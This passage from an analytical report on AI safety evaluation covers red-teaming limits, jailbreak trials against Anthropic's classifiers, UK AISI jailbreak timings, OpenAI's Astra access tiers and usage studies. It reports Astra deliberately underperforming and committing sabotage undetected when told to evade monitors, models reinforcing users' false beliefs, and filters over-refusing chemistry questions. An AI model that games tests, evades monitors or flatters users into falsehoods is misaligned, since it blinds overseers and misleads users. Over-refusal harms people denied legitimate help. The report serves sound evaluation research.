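| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score on a different test. Red-teaming alone would not have revealed what ordinary users disliked about the television guide. In questionnaires, the field testers reported no spoilers but gave its answers middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. A red-teamer trying to make the guide reveal the ending of a series has little reason to notice that it is not very useful.

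The numbers are too rough to rank the tests or the applications. The meal planner's score of 6.30 is based on a list of eight prompts, and NIST warns against comparing applications that did different tasks. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scoring method cannot yet express the uncertainty in its scores well, so it is better for describing a system than for comparing it with others.

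Even with such simple rules, violations were difficult to judge. Before their labels were calibrated, annotators decided 185 times that an application had broken a rule and 445 times that it had not, and 111 times they could not tell. Since trained annotators were unsure this often about spoilers and recipes, disagreement over stereotypes is not surprising.

### What a clean record can establish

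When a red team finds no failures, a developer may want to conclude that failures are rare. How rare the developer can conclude they are depends on the number of attempts and, more importantly, on how the testers chose them.

Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 conversations at random from those that users have with a chatbot, and none contains a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

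(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

If none of n random conversations produces a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A failure rate just below 0.1% could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. To lower the bound to one in a million, evaluators would need about 3 million random conversations without a failure, which is 18 times the number of messages at DEF CON 31.

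Red-team attempts do not support even this bound, because they are not a random sample of use. Testers look for failures on purpose, so they usually find them more often than ordinary users would. The 1,335 successes in Singapore therefore cannot be turned into a failure rate for everyday conversations, even though the testers there were imitating ordinary users. Attempts are also often not independent, and ten people who try the same trick learn little more than one person would.

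Red-teaming can also underestimate risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations are in Tamil, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1% of those but never in English. Ten million conversations would then include 5,000 dangerous answers, and testers who work only in English would find none of them, however many attempts they made. Similarly, an exercise that limits testers to three prompts per conversation cannot detect faults that appear only in long conversations.

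A clean red-teaming result means that certain people, using certain methods for a certain time, did not find a failure. This is useful to know if the testers were skilled and had good access, and a developer who publishes those details lets others judge how useful it is. ARIA's field tests come closer to measuring how often failures occur, because NIST designed them partly to show what people encounter in regular use and how often it affects them, although the testers are still volunteers with an assigned task.

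### Show, labour and standards

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found no agreement on what AI red-teaming means. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. The exercises above show how this could happen. A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a product after 50 minutes of attempts by volunteers or after several rounds of attack and repair by specialists, and a customer would not know which it had done.

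Red-teaming results are not always published. In October 2024, testers attacked AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder reports in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that the results were never made public. Kennedy and colleagues, who describe the event without giving that figure, say the testers came from the 30 best performers in the earlier public event. The companies whose products were tested may have learned from the exercise, but other developers with the same weaknesses could not.

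Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, ask who decides what red-teamers look for and who does the work. They think many exercises focus too much on speculative existential risks and too little on present harms, and they note that it is unclear how many of the problems found have been fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues' five case studies from Microsoft partly address the concern about present harms, since they include gender bias and users in distress, but only one, on the outdated video program, describes a repair. Microsoft's red team is responsible for finding risks and its product teams for fixing them, so a fault can remain after the red team has done its job.

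Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it. Testers may spend hours eliciting and reading disturbing material, much like the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI's filter. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) notes that the hazards probably vary with how testers are employed. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that testers must be able to stop when they need to and have mental health support. This is easier to arrange for a permanent team than for contest participants who work alone at home.

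Bullwinkel and colleagues also reject the idea that red-teaming could make a system completely safe. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. In their view, the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. This makes sense for fraud, where the attacker wants a profit. It is less useful against an attacker who doesn't care about the cost, and it doesn't apply when a grieving user gets a harmful reply by accident.

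Some critics urge developers to accept public or independent testing. Kennedy and colleagues cite *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from Data & Society, as one example. They argue that public bodies should organise testing events, partly because small firms that build on other companies' models may be unable to afford their own.

Standards are at an early stage. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a future standard on AI testing. In August 2026, it released a draft method for designing assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and asked for comments by 6 October, including on how to define basic terms such as "testing" and "evaluation". In September, it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. The draft framework is meant to be customisable, so two companies could follow it and still run very different tests. That flexibility is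 reasonable for products as different as a meal planner and a coding tool, but it will not give "red-teamed" a fixed meaning. A buyer would learn more from a short statement of who tested the product, for how long, with what access, and what the developer then changed.

### Who has to act

The outdated video program was an entirely technical problem. Security specialists found it, nobody disputed that it was a fault, and engineers fixed it by installing a newer version and isolating it from the network. Nabiki's case is sociotechnical at almost every step. Thinking of the prompt requires knowledge of Japanese workplaces, and annotators have to decide whether the answer is discriminatory. Engineers can then retrain the model, but they have no special authority to decide what it should say to a user who wants a pregnant colleague to leave.

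Sometimes the people who must act on a red-teaming finding work outside the developer. At the second DEF CON event, in August 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel from the model's safety programme paid for reports showing that the public needed more information about the model's purpose and hazards. The remedy for an accepted report was to change the documentation. This left the model's behaviour unchanged, so the finding could prevent harm only if people who built products with OLMo read the new warning and changed their products.

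## Tests of deployment safeguards

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through its software, so it can check who is asking, block a request or an answer, and close an account. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards far more thoroughly than others.

### One request through a protected service

Suppose an engineer at a hospital finds a flaw in its booking software. She asks a chatbot to write a program that exploits the flaw, to persuade her managers to pay for a repair. Someone who wanted to steal medical records could send the same request. A service with a full set of safeguards would handle it roughly as follows, though companies combine the steps differently.

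| Step | What happens | Software or people |
|---|---|---|
| Account and access check | The service looks up whether her account has approval for advanced security work | Software, using rules and approvals that staff decide |
| Input filter | A classifier scores the request and may block it | Software |
| The model's own refusal | The model answers, gives partial help or declines | Software, trained to follow a written policy |
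| Output filter | A classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and may cut it off | Software |
| Logging | The service stores the exchange and its scores | Software, within privacy rules |
| Human review | A reviewer reads exchanges that the filters flagged | Staff |
| Account action | The company warns, restricts or bans the user, who may appeal | Staff and rules, sometimes with automatic bans |
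| Repair | Engineers retrain a filter or change a rule after a failure | Staff |

Filters and the model's refusals work within seconds and can stop the first harmful answer. Review, bans and repairs may take days, so they mainly help against someone who needs many answers or reuses the same trick.

The best-known tests cover the filters and the model's refusals, which researchers can attack thousands of times. Testing the other steps, such as human review and ban appeals, would mean measuring how often reviewers clear a real attacker or how long a wrongly banned customer waits for a reply.

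### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

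The training data come from written rules:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. A language model without training in refusal writes questions that cover these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
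4. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
5. The researchers add harmless material from outside contractors and train the two filters, which are themselves language models, on the whole collection.

When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new data. The method probably also spares people some of the reading that OpenAI's contractors in Kenya had to do for an earlier filter. After each token, the output filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer mid-sentence.

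Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard by inviting 405 people to try to get past it and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 people took an active part. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five.

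One report at first seemed completely successful because of a programming error. The filter had flagged the answers correctly, but the error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after each flag. This is the kind of failure Leveson's argument predicts, because the fault lay in the connection between the filter and the rest of the service.

The results may overstate the danger because participants achieved many partial successes by exploiting the grading. They reworded questions until they were almost harmless, or got very long answers that scored points through sheer length. The results may also understate the danger because Anthropic paid out for answers with half the full detail, which gave participants little reason to look for a stronger attack.

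The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then trained an improved version with rules about chemical weapons and tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in the training data. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86%, with only the model's own refusals, to less than 5%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

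Anthropic's prototype had withstood human attackers but was impractical, while the practical version had withstood automated attacks. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's subject and replayed a sample of the participants' old prompts. The improved method blocked more of them than the prototype did and had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The replay is weaker evidence than a new trial would have been, because the participants had written those prompts to defeat a different system.

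### A cheaper successor

Determined testers later found ways past the 2025 design, and outside experts found some past an interim version of its successor.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished successor, also from Anthropic. The old output filter scored an answer without the question, so it could pass text that was harmful only in context. The new filter scores the two together. A single filter of this kind needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so the researchers put a much lighter check in front of it, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The model has to calculate these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing.

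Anthropic ran the system alongside the live service for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger filter, and the combination marked 0.05% for refusal. The combination used about one-fortieth as much computing power as the single new filter without the probe.

Most of the drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, cannot be due to the new design. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair of filters for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

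The evidence that the successor is harder to break is also limited. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious failure, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all eight. The old pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, a rate nearly four times as high. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time if failures occur independently. The successor is probably more robust, but one failure is too few to estimate by how much.

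### When layers miss the same attacks

Both designs use layers of safeguards because one may catch what another misses. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of prompts from their trial. The attack success rate was 14% with the model's own refusals alone, 2% after they added the input filter, and 0.5% with both filters.

How much layers help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose a service has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is

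0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%

or 10 attacks in 10,000. Now suppose half of each layer's misses come from one blind spot that all three share. Of 10,000 attacks, 500 fall in the blind spot and get past everything. Each layer also misses 500 of the other 9,500, but if those misses are independent, only one or two attacks get past all three. The total is about 501, or 5%. Each layer is exactly as good as before, yet 50 times as many attacks succeed. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would stop about one more.

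Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of shared errors. On attacks from human testers, two separate filters gave more similar scores than the probe and a filter did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. A developer who can add one more layer should therefore prefer one that works differently from the others.

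If the staff who write the constitution overlook a danger, a filter trained on that constitution and reviewers who use it may miss the danger too. Asking people from elsewhere might help, as it did with caste in Singapore, but adding another classifier would not help much.

### Five thousand flags

Harmful requests are rare, which causes a different problem for the people who deal with flags. Suppose 100 in a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while flagging 0.5% of harmless ones. The filter raises

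100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false positives

That makes about 5,100 flags, of which under 2% are right.

If a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag, reviewing the flags from a million requests takes about 255 hours. She sees about 53 false alarms for every real attack. If she dismissed every flag unread, she would be right 98% of the time but miss every attack the filter had caught. So many false alarms give her good reason to distrust the filter, whereas the oversight experiments mostly studied people who trusted a machine too much.

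Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, 98% of its flags would still be false alarms. If it instead flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests and still caught 95 attacks, it would raise about 595 flags, and 16% of them would be correct. This is why a small reduction in false positives can be worth a lot of engineering effort. Sending flagged requests to a second filter, as Anthropic's successor system does, also helps by keeping a false alarm from immediately becoming a refusal.

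The 5,000 false positives are harmless requests that the service blocks or delays. The average is one in 200, but some users encounter more of these errors than others. Sharma and colleagues' filters caused more wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the filters did. A chemistry teacher might run into the safeguards every week, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never notice them. A rule that bans accounts after three flags would then ban many chemistry teachers. Reviewers who can see an account's history may be able to tell a teacher from an attacker, but only if the company gives them enough time.

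### How long it takes an expert

Most of the figures above are companies' reports on their own products. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body originally called the AI Safety Institute, tests safeguards from outside the companies. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. They record how much expert time the search took.

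The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was taking longer. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes with a publicly known method. For another model, released six months later, it took more than 7 hours and a new method. In February 2026 the institute reported that even the best-defended systems could be broken.

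Expert time is a useful measure because it still shows progress when every system eventually fails, but the comparison covers only two models and the result depends on who does the testing. The institute also warns that a model's compliance does not show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. It expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert, but an attacker may not have to do the seven hours of work if someone else publishes the method. The developer then has to notice the attack and repair the filter before many people copy it, so how much protection those hours provide depends partly on logging and staff. The institute also works on repairs, and its joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

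Progress has been uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for other harmful requests to the same model. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defences.

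### Restricted access to Astra

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes restricting access by checking users in advance, which may distinguish a hospital engineer from a thief. OpenAI restricts access this way for GPT-6 Astra, whose skill at attacking computers is also useful for defending them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

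The safeguards include the model's refusals, classifiers around it, and later detection of misuse. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The remaining 8.5% had to get past the other safeguards. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so two people can send the same request and get different answers. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model has to treat identical requests alike, provided that OpenAI has identified the higher-risk accounts correctly.

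OpenAI also monitors Astra's own actions, in case the model exceeds its instructions even when the user isn't malicious. Classifiers check its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action before the model continues. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. This shows that the monitors can miss deliberate evasion, but not that Astra tends to commit sabotage. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

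At launch, customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for security specialists. OpenAI's help pages show that it had not done so by late November.

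| Access | Who can get it | Help with security work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified adults and approved organisations | Fewer refusals on several models, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and a specialised older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | A version of Astra for vulnerability research |

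OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Later that month it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which it also rates Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

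In early tests, the new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the refusals and tightened the default limits. It acknowledges that the limits block some legitimate vulnerability research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

### Who gets in, and what happens to the rest

Individuals who want access to Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions.

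The hospital engineer could therefore apply for Blue by herself, but Astra would keep its standard safeguards. It would help her write the exploit only if her hospital got approval for Red. Someone who maintains a widely used free program in his spare time may have no organisation to apply through, although a flaw in his program could affect far more people than one in the hospital's booking system.

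The rules also require users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. A model cannot directly confirm that permission, so this condition relies on OpenAI's review of applicants, its monitoring and the customer's honesty.

A user who thinks a safeguard wrongly blocked a defensive request can send the details to OpenAI's support staff. OpenAI may offer another attempt to an applicant who fails verification, but support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

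After correcting a technical issue in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised for the error and told users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user's complaint on the company's forum, describes losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new verification. The complaint has not been independently confirmed, but it is consistent with the policy.

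OpenAI has a plausible reason for keeping the checks secret, since explaining them would help impostors as well as honest applicants. But its decisions need not be final, because a second staff member could review the evidence and correct a mistake without telling the applicant how the checks work.

The 91.5% refusal rate does not measure how well the approval process works. Researchers could submit fake applications and count how many succeed, which would measure how much protection the process gives. They could also track applications from genuine security workers and count how many OpenAI rejects, which would measure part of the burden on defenders.

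### Why open weights leave the safeguards behind

Almost all the steps in the engineer's case happen on the developer's servers, so someone who runs downloaded weights on his own computer can skip them. Even a probe is extra software that he can choose not to run.

When a model's weights are released, its trained refusals come with them, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove these refusals cheaply. The developer also cannot fix copies that other people already have. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, the approach taken in *Deep Ignorance*, may still work after release. The institute considers the early evidence promising but does not yet know how well filtering works in practice.

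Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay misuse. The institute's 2025 report cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in capability. It argues that this delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare. For Astra, preparation largely means finding and repairing software flaws before an unrestricted model can exploit them. Restricting access slows this work for independent researchers and other defenders who cannot get approval, so OpenAI has to weigh the attackers it keeps out against the repairs those defenders would have made.

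## Measurements of systems in use

Tests of safeguards mostly show how a system behaves when somebody attacks it. To learn how it behaves the rest of the time, researchers have to study it while people use it. The table lists five common ways to do this.

| Method | What researchers do | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled logs | Count events in a sample of conversations or actions | The company that runs the service |
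| Automatic classification | Have a language model label conversations, so that staff see only totals and summaries | The company that runs the service |
| Follow-up of outcomes | Compare a decision with records of what happened later | The agency or firm that made the decision |
| Incident databases | Collect reports of failures and harm | Usually the public, through an open website |
| Field tests | Ask volunteers to use a system for their own purposes, then question them | The evaluator |

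Strauss and colleagues point out that only AI companies can see their users' logs and their own reports of safety incidents. Outsiders therefore mostly study incidents reported in the press. A public incident database can alert people to a new kind of failure, but it cannot show how common the failure is. If it contains 50 reports about one chatbot and 10 about another, the first may be more dangerous, or it may just have more users and press coverage. Field tests such as NIST's do record how many people took part, but the participants know they are in a test.

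### Estimating how many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

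For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% of users is about 1.2 million people a week. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them suicidal, because some people in any population this large are in crisis, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

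To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, asked clinicians to review its definitions, and used software to flag conversations. When a sign is this rare, small errors in the software matter a lot. Let r be the share of affected users whom the software catches, and f the share of unaffected users whom it wrongly flags. Then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

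Suppose the software flags 0.15% of users and catches 80% of those affected. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of unaffected users, the true share is about 0.125%, or 1 million people. If it wrongly flags 0.10%, the true share is about 0.063%, or 500,000 people. One extra false alarm per 2,000 users would therefore halve the estimate. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but its announcement gives neither the share of affected users the software catches nor the share of unaffected users it wrongly flags. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

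OpenAI also used live traffic to measure the effect of an update to its GPT-5 model. It estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65% rarer in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% rarer in conversations about emotional reliance. Its tests before release suggested larger improvements. Failures fell from 73% to 8% (a drop of 89%) on more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, and from 50% to 3% (a drop of 94%) on a similar set about emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, these tests were built around cases that its existing models got wrong. This is one likely reason for the difference, because a new model has more room to improve on such cases than on ordinary ones. The announcement doesn't give the failure rate in live traffic, so outsiders cannot work out how many bad replies remained.

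Two months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. Tests with short conversations would miss this fault. In October OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. The company designed that test itself and did not publish a corresponding figure for long conversations in live traffic.

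### Conversations that weaken a user's judgement

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and other institutions, looked for subtler harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, moral judgements that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following him, or write all of a user's messages in a romance for the user to copy.

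The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without staff reading them:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. Where the risk was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message.
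3. The larger model described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe risks to moral judgement and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Claude encouraged a belief the user already held more often than it invented a falsehood. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%).

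These averages combine topics with very different levels of risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company could therefore lower its average just by attracting more programmers.

The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they do not account for classifier errors. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe". The first step also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been kept. In some conversations where the user was flagged as treating Claude as a master, the user had told Claude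 to call him "Master". The researchers advise against treating their rates as precise.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, which they often showed by expressing regret. Training a model to please users could therefore reward it for misleading them when they don't notice.

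### Supervising agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people oversee Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they want to. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

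| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Someone who approves every action can object by refusing one, so part of the rise in interruptions may come from users interrupting where they would once have refused. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it was published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

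Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of all interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. More importantly, Anthropic did not count the errors that users let through, so with an interruption rate of 9%, users may have caught most errors or very few.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified 73% of them as involving a person in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, which makes the human involvement figures too high, but it could not see any checks that customers made later. Anthropic also couldn't reliably link separate actions by the same agent, so it could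 miss a harmful plan made of steps that each looked harmless.

Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about overseers' attention supports that conclusion, but the usage figures don't show that watching and interrupting catches more errors than approving each action.

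### A hotline with faulty scores

To measure how many errors overseers catch, researchers have to know when the system was wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The county's child-welfare hotline had introduced a statistical tool in August 2016. When someone reported possible neglect or abuse, the tool used public records to give the case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to be removed from home was high enough, investigation became the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

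The fault sometimes made the tool read entries in those records as zero and display the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for default investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the staff's suspicions were often right.

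These results are more encouraging than the laboratory experiments on automation bias, but they do not show that staff caught most errors. Staff mostly followed scores that were too high, unless the score was in the top range. The recalculated score is itself a prediction, so a family whose original score was wrongly inflated may still have needed a visit. Some records had also changed between the call and the recalculation. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, it would look as though staff had spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the software fault did.

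They suggest that the staff did well partly because they heard the call themselves, could open the original records, and were experienced in deciding without a score. A welfare office that hides the records or replaces experienced staff might get worse results from the same tool. It is not known whether people hired after the tool was introduced would catch as many errors, and Bainbridge's irony of automation gives some reason to doubt it.

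### Causes, silence and people outside the logs

Usage studies can detect problems that are too rare for a small test. If 1 conversation in 1,300 carries a severe risk of false beliefs, a sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 46% chance of containing none. Before release, a developer has no ordinary conversations with the new model to sample and cannot observe how people's habits change over hundreds of sessions.

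It is harder to explain a trend than to measure it. Among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk to the user's judgement rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. The new models may have caused the rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. As models improved, fewer people may have complained about simple mistakes, which would make the risky conversations a larger share of those rated. A company could separate some of these causes by giving a changed model to a random half of its users, but it could not ethically do this with a change it expected to hurt people.

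Logs also omit harm that nobody reports to the system. A user who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to say so, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. When staff in Allegheny County decided against an investigation, no social worker visited, and the study therefore has no count of the children left in danger.

Effects on people who never used the system are the hardest to measure. Some Claude users asked for a verdict on a partner, and Claude told them he was "toxic" or a "narcissist". The log contains only the user's account of him and the break-up. To learn what happened to him, researchers would have to interview people or search court and complaint records, which an AI company doesn't hold.

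### Opening the logs to outsiders

Strauss and colleagues found few papers on deployed systems and argue that outsiders cannot fill this gap without access to companies' data. They propose that verified academics get limited samples, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators be able to demand whatever they need. The data would include usage logs, records of how the system operated, and details of each model version, so that researchers could link changes in behaviour to changes in the model.

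Privacy is a serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing a name may not hide who they are. Strauss and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. This works well for totals across millions of users but is less useful for checking whether a classifier mistook a short story for a suicidal message, because somebody has to read the text. In the agent study, privacy rules prevented Anthropic's own researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

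Companies also fear lawsuits, because logs can contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues want legal protection for firms that share data and for the researchers who study it. Their model is American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and shields them from civil claims over reports made in good faith. For AI, such protection should cover only the sharing itself. If it also covered the harm that the data revealed, injured users would lose their right to sue.

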